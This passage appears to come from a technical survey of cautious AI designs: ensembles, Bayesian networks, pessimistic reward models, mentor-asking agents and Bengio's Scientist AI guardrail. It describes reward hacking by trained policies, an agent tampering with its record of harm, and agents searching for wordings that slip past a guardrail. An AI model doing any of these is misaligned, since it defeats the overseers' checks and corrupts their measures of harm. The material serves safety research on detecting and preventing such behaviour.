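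The best reply is that a network might learn caution as a general skill. If its training data contained many different sources that changed abruptly after some new event, the loss would penalize overconfident predictions that earlier patterns would continue. The simplest rule that fits such data might be to become less certain after anything new, and this rule could extend to events absent from the training data. Training on the output of random programs supplies some data of this kind. The argument is plausible, and a developer could test it by excluding certain types of change from training and checking the network's forecasts when they occur.

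Even so, learned caution would be useful only if it were strong enough. When L is modest, a forecast probability of ruin of 0.002 triggers an override, and a network could plausibly learn from examples to make such a forecast. But no experiment on frequencies or calibration comes close to the resolution that a very large L requires.

The warning about KL penalties requires a lower bound on the probability of only one harmful pattern, such as the teacher's silence, whereas a guarantee requires one for every event the designers want to prevent. The experiments on digits, short strings and multiple-choice questions do not measure these bounds, because their test inputs all come from the same kind of source as the training data.

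## Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks in unfamiliar situations

The cautious agents described in earlier sections keep many hypotheses and become careful when those hypotheses disagree. Ordinary training produces one network, which makes one prediction for each input. Researchers can use several methods to get more predictions or to build caution into a single network. Each method replaces a step in the idealized designs.

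| Substitute | What the developer does | Step it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different random starts and compares their outputs | Keeping a set of the most probable hypotheses |
| Bayesian neural network | Draws many settings of the weights from an estimated posterior | Computing the posterior |
| Pessimistic reward model | Trains a reward model to give low scores where the data allow it | Taking the worst value that any plausible hypothesis predicts |
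| Request rule | Gives control to an expert when a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold | Calling the mentor |

An ensemble or Bayesian neural network can fail as a substitute for an idealized Bayesian agent because it includes too few hypotheses, because its hypotheses all make the same mistakes, or because its prior gives too little weight to a hypothesis that would have predicted the danger. Training more networks of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

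### Why one prediction is not enough

Suppose two models predict whether a demonstrator will turn left or right. If both give each direction a probability of 0.5, they both predict a random choice. If one gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, their average is still 0.5 for each direction. The conservative imitator takes the lowest probability that either model gives each direction and adds these together. The sum is 1 in the first case, so it never asks for help, and 0 in the second, so it always does. A single network that outputs 0.5 for each direction could correspond to either case.

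The members of a deep ensemble can give visibly different predictions. So can the hypotheses in a Bayesian neural network, which treats every setting of its weights as a hypothesis. The network's forecast is the Bayes mixture over all of them.

Nobody can compute this mixture exactly for a useful network. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Another method that needs little computation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units at each prediction and measures how much the output varies. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights and records its position at intervals. It is far more accurate, but takes hours on eight graphics processors even for small image classifiers.

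### Near-exact inference on altered images

When a low-compute approximation of Bayesian inference performs badly, it is hard to know whether the problem is Bayes' rule or the approximation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, largely removed this doubt by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate method. They wanted to explain an earlier result with ResNet-20, an image classifier. In that result, the Bayesian version was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

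The same pattern appeared in smaller networks. After training on handwritten digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while an ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, Bayesian networks of one design were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single conventional network. On a second collection of everyday photographs, however, the Bayesian network beat a single conventional network, though not the ensemble.

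The cause is easiest to see in the digit images, which always have black corners. A black pixel has the value 0, so the network multiplies a corner pixel's weight by 0 on every training example. The data therefore contain no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for that weight.

Suppose the prior for every weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and noise raises 100 of these pixels from 0 to 1. In each sampled network, the input to each first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. Averaging the forecasts would cancel these changes in a model that is linear in its weights, but it doesn't here, because the units pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with 0.

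Conventional training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks a weight to 0 if it doesn't help fit the data. Noise in the corners therefore has no effect on the trained network. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem extends to any fixed linear relation among the inputs. For instance, if two pixels always have the same brightness, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference.

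### Exact inference inherits the prior's blind spots

Neither the hypothesis class nor the inference causes this failure. Conventional training finds a good answer in the same class, and the sampler represents the prior accurately wherever the data provide no information.

The bound on an ideal Bayesian predictor's total error allows such failures. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the bound is 3,000 nats, enough for about 4,300 forecasts no better than a coin toss. All of them could come immediately after the inputs change. A classifier that receives no labels for the altered images can't recover by learning from its errors on them.

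However, accuracy does not guarantee caution. The sampled networks may disagree about an image with bright corners, which would prompt an agent that asks for help whenever its hypotheses disagree to do so. But the amount of disagreement depends on the prior's standard deviation, which is unrelated to how dangerous a bright corner is. With a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the change in the example shrinks from 1 to 0.01, and the networks would probably all agree.

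Suppose the corner pixel is a warning light that was off throughout training, and the agent should stop when it comes on. Under the bell-curve prior, the light's weight is as likely to push the agent towards continuing as towards stopping. The priors of the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs include the hypothesis that a new event is catastrophic, but Bayes' rule cannot add that hypothesis to a prior that omits it.

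The conventional ensemble is no more cautious. It does well on noisy corners because every member has learned to ignore them, so every member would ignore the warning light too. Without the penalty on large weights, the weights on the corners would keep their random starting values and the members might disagree, but they would also be less resistant to harmless noise.

To improve accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first layer's weights very little variance in any direction in which the training inputs never vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks were about as accurate as deep ensembles, although they still did worse than conventionally trained networks on photographs with altered contrast. The prior makes the network ignore new kinds of input, which is sensible if the novelty is noise, but Golden Handcuffs does the opposite.

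Even with a good prior, an agent would need enough samples to include unlikely hypotheses. Izmailov and colleagues ran their sampler for 100 iterations and discarded the first ten. A pessimistic agent that acts on the worst prediction from the remaining 90 networks will almost certainly miss a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a million.

### Removing unsafe weights from the posterior

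A Bayesian network's posterior can also contain dangerous hypotheses that the agent then acts on. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) studies controllers that draw their weights from the posterior. The weights are drawn from a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, so there is usually some chance of drawing weights that produce an unsafe action. The paper describes such networks as usually "unsafe by default" and adds that a 99.9% safety guarantee is inadequate for a system used in millions of vehicles.

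They solve this by finding a range around each weight's mean within which every setting is safe, and rejecting any sample outside it. To prove that a range is safe, they train a second network to mark out a set of states. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no action by a permitted controller may lead out of it. A separate program checks these conditions by solving constraints. If the program finds a counterexample, they train the second network on that counterexample and try again.

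A successful check covers unlimited time and doesn't depend on the probability the posterior assigns to each controller. It replaces the whole probabilistic safety argument, but the designer must supply exact descriptions of the unsafe states and of how the system responds to actions, neither of which the pessimistic agent needs. Nobody could write those descriptions for an agent on the open internet.

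### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model developers can apply pessimism to the reward alone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the average score with two conservative rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from the average. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with the variance multiplied by 0.5.

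| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A bad answer that all five overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer that only one model overrates has a higher average score than the sound answer, but the conservative rules reject it. None of the rules, including averaging, rejects the answer that all five models overrate. Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. The conservative imitator similarly depends on at least one leading model giving a harmful action a low enough probability.

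A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human opinion and labelled the training data for the five smaller models. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, the conservative rules kept the true score from falling as the number of samples grew, and raised the final score by up to about 75% over a single model. Averaging did not prevent the fall when the labels were noisy.

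Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably. So this kind of pessimism helps, at least when the true reward is another neural network's score.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached less optimistic conclusions. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 resulting models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But two models fine-tuned from different pretrained copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 sampled answers was best. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved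 the policy away from its starting point, so it partly reflected how unfamiliar the policy's answers had become.

Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. The comparison used a larger reward model to measure how often the best of 64 sampled summaries of online posts beat an ordinary sample.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models that share their pretraining | 87.3% |
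| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five exploits that the ensemble did not stop. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. A policy trained to be helpful presented about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.

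In each case, the members of the ensemble rewarded the same habit. This supports the earlier objection from Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski that networks from one training process will make the same mistakes. Because the hypotheses are correlated, a sixth network from the same process might well share the habit. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members extrapolate in similar ways far from their training data. They expect the same weakness in other methods that do not measure how far an input is from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout.

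Ensembles whose members share most of a network appear to work about as well as ensembles of separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design in which three reward estimates share almost all of one network, and finds that it performs much like three separate models. Sharing saves compute, but the result also suggests that the separate models' estimates were not very independent to begin with. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that a shared model resisted reward hacking better when they added small trainable modules throughout it than when they changed only its last layer.

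### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a simple proof that agreement among judges is weak evidence of an answer's quality. The paper treats each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. Suppose four judges all give an answer 8 points. Its quality may be 8 and their errors 0, or its quality may be 5 and their errors all +3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. That requires outside information about quality or an assumption about the errors.

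They also calculate how many independent judges a group is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even infinitely many judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured the judges' errors against another learned judge, whose own random errors would look like errors shared by all the others.

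Searching harder uses up the benefit of the ensemble. Under their assumptions, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most

√( 2v · ln K )

where v measures the size of the group's average error and K is the number of answers searched. By this bound, a group worth 1.5 judges searching 32^1.5 answers, or about 180, is as exposed as one judge searching 32. Four truly independent judges could search about a million answers before reaching the same exposure. This is an upper limit, so actual overestimates may be smaller.

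In a test on school mathematics problems, using several judges instead of one gave a real but modest gain. A small model produced 32 attempts at each problem, and different groups of judges picked one. When five judges' scores were averaged, the chosen attempt was correct on 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points above the average single judge. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt, so the group chose a wrong attempt on most of the problems it could have got right. Using the lowest score instead of the average raised the figure to 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

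Some methods assume that disagreement tracks error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's score when several value estimates differ or when human raters disagree. It explicitly assumes that a function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. If so, a pessimistic agent would have a true worst case, but Afrin and Shihab's argument implies that one cannot confirm the assumption from the value estimates alone. They also cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors.

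### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also search for the pessimistic hypothesis directly, without hoping that it turns up in an ensemble. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains a single reward model r to minimize

V(best of n) − V(reference) + β · loss

where V(best of n) is the average score that r gives to its own favourite among n sampled answers, V(reference) is the average score it gives to an ordinary policy's answers, and the loss measures how badly r predicts human preferences. Training therefore lowers the score of whatever the model currently likes best, unless the human data support that score. This approximates the idealized minimum over hypotheses that fit the data.

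The table gives the results on the summarization task. Each cell contains the share of comparisons won against human summaries, followed by the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, KL 9.2 | 7.2%, KL 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0%, KL 11.6 | 40.8%, KL 114.0 |

Pessimism almost completely replaced the penalty, but the best pessimistic result was barely above the ordinary method's 40.2%. The gain was larger on a task of continuing film reviews, where the pessimistic version scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0. All the summarization models had about 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged the summaries, so an error it shared with the reward model could have gone unnoticed.

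The accompanying theorem bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be than any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well. It again assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward function is in the model class. The bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5 and 95% confidence, bringing the bound below 1 takes more than 500 million human comparisons, even with the most favourable values of the other terms. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

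The method can also miss a hypothesis because it searches too narrowly. It lowers scores only for answers chosen as the best of 64 samples, and choosing the best of 64 changes a policy by at most 3.2 nats. The final policy was 114 nats from the reference. Although the two figures are not exactly comparable, because the sampling used a different level of randomness, the pessimism probably had to generalize well beyond the answers used to train it. It did so on summaries, but nothing in the training ensures that it would do so for a dangerous plan that never appears among the samples.

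Caution at one stage of training may cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset increased reward hacking when reasoning models later continued training on their own new attempts. The conservative training kept the policy close to a reference rather than lowering uncertain rewards, so the result doesn't contradict the success on summaries. It does count against the assumption that a model that starts closer to its reference is safer to train further.

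### Asking an expert for help

In the idealized designs, the agent detects disagreement so that it can call a mentor in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this step in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that when the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent often runs past it to the end of the level. The agent seems to have learned to move right, which is an example of inner misalignment.

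Trinh and colleagues let such an agent hand individual steps to an expert, a second network trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tested each method of deciding when to ask the expert on 1,000 levels and compared success at equal rates of asking. Five methods used the agent's action probabilities, for example by asking when the probability of its most likely action was below a threshold. All five did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others.

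The agent mostly asked for help too late. It seldom asked when it met the coin in an unusual place, but asked at the far right wall, after running past the coin and finding that the level did not end. When Trinh and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 20% of the steps in training levels would fall below it, the agent also asked on about 20% of the steps in the new levels, so overall it was no less confident in the unfamiliar situation.

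They then tried an anomaly detector, a separate model trained to recognize unusual observations. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the screen image. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the methods based on choice probabilities. Random requests are spread evenly over the level, so some come before the mistake. An agent that asks on a tenth of its steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any 20 steps.

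Better-timed requests for help could improve the results a great deal. As an upper benchmark, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two rules for when to ask, which a developer could not do in practice. With either rule, the agent did far better than with random asking, and better than the expert playing alone. With the rule based on the screen image, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. With the rule based on the agent's internal representation, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without. That rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was, and seemed not to detect the coin at all.

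Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, because the agent never needed to see it to earn its reward. The failure therefore begins before the request rule is applied. The choice probabilities come from one network, so there are too few hypotheses to compare. But an ensemble might not help if every member had learned to move right and ignore the coin, because a cautious mentor rule needs at least one hypothesis in which the coin's position matters.

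More varied training can provide evidence for that hypothesis. In the 2021 experiments, agents ran past the coin less often when it was placed randomly in some training levels. Varied training helps when developers can guess what will change, but the idealized mentor rule was meant for changes that nobody anticipated. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly distinguish their design from methods that learn when to defer by comparing the success rates of a model and a human expert. Such a comparison needs a record of similar cases, which an agent doesn't have in a situation it has never met.

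## Scientist AI and a guarantee stated for the trained predictor

In the CoinRun experiments, the same network chose the moves and decided when to ask for help, so it could not ask about a coin it had never learned to notice. A developer can instead have one system propose actions and another estimate the harm they might do. Yoshua Bengio, working with Michael Cohen and others, has studied this arrangement in two papers. One proves bounds for an ideal Bayesian estimator of harm, and the other tries to state a guarantee for the network that training produces.

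### Bounding harm with a cautious hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if harm is too likely. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and its true probability depends on the true theory of the world, which nobody knows. If a set of theories includes the true one, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability. But a set containing every conceivable theory would always include one that predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to consider only plausible theories.

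Suppose three theories remain about what a proposed action would do.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average probability of harm across the theories is about 1.5%, so a guardrail that uses this average with a 5% limit allows the action. Bengio and colleagues analyse two more cautious rules. The product rule finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, here theory 3, and uses its estimate of 60%. The top-set rule builds a set of leading theories as the conservative imitator does, and uses the highest estimate in the set. That estimate is 2% when α = 0.05, which excludes theory 3 from the set, and 60% when α = 0.01, which includes it.

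If the observations are independent draws from one source and the true theory has positive prior weight, that theory's posterior probability approaches 1. From some point on, the product rule therefore never underestimates the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not specify when that point comes.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent, and the true theory's posterior may never approach 1. The guarantee then relies on the true theory's posterior being unlikely to fall far below its prior weight w, a fact also used in the pessimistic agent's safety theorem. Each new observation z multiplies the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior by ξ(z)/μ(z), where ξ(z) is the mixture's probability for z and μ(z) is the true one. Averaged over observations drawn from μ, this factor is at most the sum of ξ(z) over all z, which is 1. The reciprocal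 starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δw.

As with the conservative imitator, the true theory then stays in the top set if α is less than δw, so the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm. For a theory with a prior weight of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.005. The product rule gives a much weaker guarantee here, because the corresponding bound is the largest product divided by δw. In the table that is 0.012/0.005, or 2.4, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

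The top-set rule also helps when an agent might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the system records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the data can't separate them, just as they couldn't separate BoMAI's world-models A and B. The guardrail can work without separating them, because if α is small enough, both theories probably stay in the top set until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

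### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms has some of ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward is this average plus random noise. The 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible lists have equal prior weights, and there are few enough that a computer can update the posterior exactly. The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

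For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that knew the hidden list. It prevented almost all explosions when the limit on harm was low, but allowed many when the limit was 10% per step, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The guardrail that averages over the posterior also prevented explosions when the limit was low. At higher limits, explosions were frequent and the agent generally earned less than under the guardrail that knew the list.

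When α was close to 1, the top-set rule seldom rejected anything, and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse.

With 1,024 equally weighted lists, the theorem gives a confidence of 1 − 1,024α. Confidence of 90% requires α below about 0.0001, and above about 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee therefore applies only at small, cautious values of α, where the agent could do little. At large values of α, the rule usually underestimated the harm of actions that were 50% likely to cause an explosion, but overestimated the harm of most safer actions.

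This experiment met the theorem's conditions by construction and used no neural network. Two of the problems Bengio and colleagues leave open are how to correct for the errors of a learned estimator and how to make sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in that estimator.

### A predictor of what is true

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the learned estimator directly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design, Scientist AI, is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

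The central component is a neural network Q, the Predictor. A query consists of a context x and a statement y, and Q(y | x) is the network's estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The training target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The prior favours models with short descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues assume realizability. They call a predictor honest if it reports this posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

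Before training, a program marks every record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, which is true even if what they said is false. For example, the dataset would contain the fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, rather than the claim itself.

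For each recorded claim, a second network, the Explainer, must propose "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Q then assigns this explanation a probability, and training adjusts Q according to how well the explanation accounts for the records. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and that a laboratory reports success with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. After two independent reports of success, the probability that the drug works is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If the manufacturer advertises the drug whether or not it works, even a thousand advertisements leave the probability unchanged. A network trained to continue text would instead learn how often people praise the drug. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarizes the change as training a network to predict what is probably true instead of what a human would say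 next.

This works only if the network learns the intended meaning of "true". It might instead learn to treat "X is true" as "an expert would say X", which would reintroduce imitation. Bengio and colleagues argue that the intended meaning is a better explanation of the data, because an explanation has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims all at once. They present this as an assumption to test in experiments, for example with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim. They give requirements for the marking step but leave the algorithm for later.

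### Training that ignores consequences

Predictions can change what they predict. If a respected system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A developer who kept whichever network was most accurate after deployment could end up favouring networks whose forecasts cause the events they describe.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the actual or expected results of people using the network's answers. The developer can add later events to the dataset for a future training run, but cannot use them to choose between current networks. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and choosing versions by how much users like them.

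The Predictor may still answer questions about the consequences of its own answers, because the design treats releasing an answer as an action taken from outside the Predictor. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the released forecast is low and a 90% chance if it is high. Either forecast, 5% or 90%, would be accurate if released. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the less harmful outcome. Any goal the system has would be in this code rather than in the network's weights.

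A mathematical version of the requirement uses symmetries of the prior. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a query and to its relabelled version whenever the relabelling changes only future events and leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ has this property. In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right along a line, and released forecasts influence its moves. If the prior is symmetric between left and right, forecasts that push the marker right at position 3 must push it left equally strongly at −3, and they cannot push it either way at 0. Such a predictor cannot guide the marker to +5 from wherever it is, but it could still keep guiding the marker back to 0, because that behaviour is symmetric.

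Q will make asymmetric errors during training, so the paper requires the symmetry only of the training process and its loss. It acknowledges that this is hard to verify from behaviour, and it leaves the exact relation between the symmetry and the plain-language rule for future work. In real situations the past usually distinguishes one outcome from another, so few symmetries may remain to provide protection.

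### When a predictor is dangerous

The scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. Designers choose a harmful event H. The log-odds of H are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses Q to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase is at least a threshold α. For example, if H has a probability of 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.1 withholds the answer.

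Small increases can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the whole deployment. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe in total, compared with never answering. They measure this increase with the ideal posterior Pₙ because the true probability is unknown.

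This guardrail uses a probability averaged over theories by posterior weight, whereas the rules tested on the bandit take a maximum over plausible theories. Suppose a theory with a posterior weight of 0.001 predicts that an answer would certainly cause H, while all the others predict no effect. If H otherwise has a probability of one in a million, the answer raises its log-odds by 6.9, and a guardrail with α = 0.1 withholds it. If H otherwise has a probability of 1%, the increase is about 0.095, which is below α, so the guardrail allows the answer. A top-set rule that included the theory would reject the answer in both cases.

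### Safety in the limit

The simpler of the paper's two safety results concerns unlimited training. As Q approaches Pₙ, the decisions of the guardrail based on Q approach those of an ideal guardrail based on Pₙ. If the ideal guardrail keeps the total increase in log-odds within A_safe, the trained system does too in the limit.

The paper assumes that training produces this convergence. Under Assumption 4.13, the share of deployment queries on which Q differs from Pₙ by more than a shrinking margin approaches zero as training continues. The experiments on digits and bit strings found rough agreement with Bayesian sampling on familiar inputs, but no experiment has tested convergence to a posterior over statements about the world.

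The assumption also allows exceptions at every stage of training. If Q is badly wrong on one query in a million, a guardrail that screens a billion actions will misjudge about a thousand of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend wide margins in safety-critical uses. The number of exceptions matters less than whether an agent is searching for them. An agent that wants approval and can try many wordings of a plan will tend to submit one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The result applies to that deployment only if the assumption covers the queries such an agent produces, which requires training to produce a Q whose errors the agent's search can't find. The paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope.

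It is also difficult to penalize the network for departing from Pₙ when nobody can compute Pₙ. The usual loss is enough for recorded observations, but a query about whether a new action would cause a disaster has no recorded answer. The penalty then has to come from inconsistency with the network's other answers, such as those about the mechanisms involved. Bengio and colleagues require a loss whose only minimum is Pₙ, but they do not construct one.

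### A bound for every step of training

Training passes through many imperfect predictors long before Q reaches its target, and developers will deploy one of them. The main theorem concerns the probability that this predictor is dangerous. Training starts from random weights and uses random batches, so each step has a probability distribution over predictors. The theorem groups these predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far each one is from Pₙ overall.

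- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among networks with random initial weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors within any band, at any step.

The theorem is

P(dangerous predictor at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, and the initial share is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it cannot exceed the largest of the bands' bounds. The invented figures below illustrate the bound.

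| Loss band | Share of training runs in the band | Dangerous at the start | Dangerous after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Middle | 30% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Low | 60% | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Here R_shell is 10⁻¹², from the high band, and C_bad is 1,000, from the low band. The bound is 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous predictor in a billion training runs. The actual probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

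If C_bad were 10¹¹ instead, the bound would be 0.1, and if it were 10¹², the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. All these values satisfy the theorem's condition, Requirement 5.23, which requires only that C_bad be finite. Safety therefore depends on the size of C_bad, which the theorem does not limit. Bengio and colleagues say that the bound follows from the requirement by algebra, and that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

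C_bad compares gradient descent with random sampling at equal loss, much as the experiment with a million digit classifiers did. The 50-fold excess that experiment found among rarer functions would be harmless if R_shell were 10⁻¹², but a million runs are too few to show how training affects the probability of outcomes that rare.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies for each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

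This estimate's weak point is its assumption that errors in the 10,000 answers are independent, because one set of weights produces them all. If one network in a million has a flaw that makes it approve every such reply, the share of dangerous predictors is at least 10⁻⁶, however many replies the harm requires. The reward models described in the previous section made the same kinds of mistake even when pretrained separately, and answers from one network should have even more in common. The estimate should depend on the number of independent faults the harm requires, which might be as few as one.

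A predictor has a simple flaw of this kind if it gives nearly the same probability of harm whether or not the scaffold releases a reply. If it gives 0.501 for releasing and 0.500 for withholding, the log-odds differ by only 0.004, so the guardrail approves the reply, and it would approve every other reply for the same reason. An untrained network whose outputs all start near 0.5 would behave like this. Bengio and colleagues argue that starting near 0.5 favours safety, because a dangerous error requires a very low estimate of harm. That is correct for a guardrail that rejects any reply with an estimated chance of harm above a fixed threshold, such as 1%. But the rule in their formal definition uses only the difference between the two estimates, so the guardrail would approve replies when both estimates start near 0.5.

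If the chatbot's replies are in fact harmful, most untrained predictors would be dangerous. R_shell, which is set by the worst band, would then be close to 1, and the main bound would be uninformative. A refined bound in the paper's appendix avoids this by treating each band separately and weighting it by how often training ends there, so an untrained network's band would hardly count at the end of a successful run. A designer could also combine the difference rule with an absolute limit. But the example shows that a failure can involve thousands of wrong answers and still be simple.

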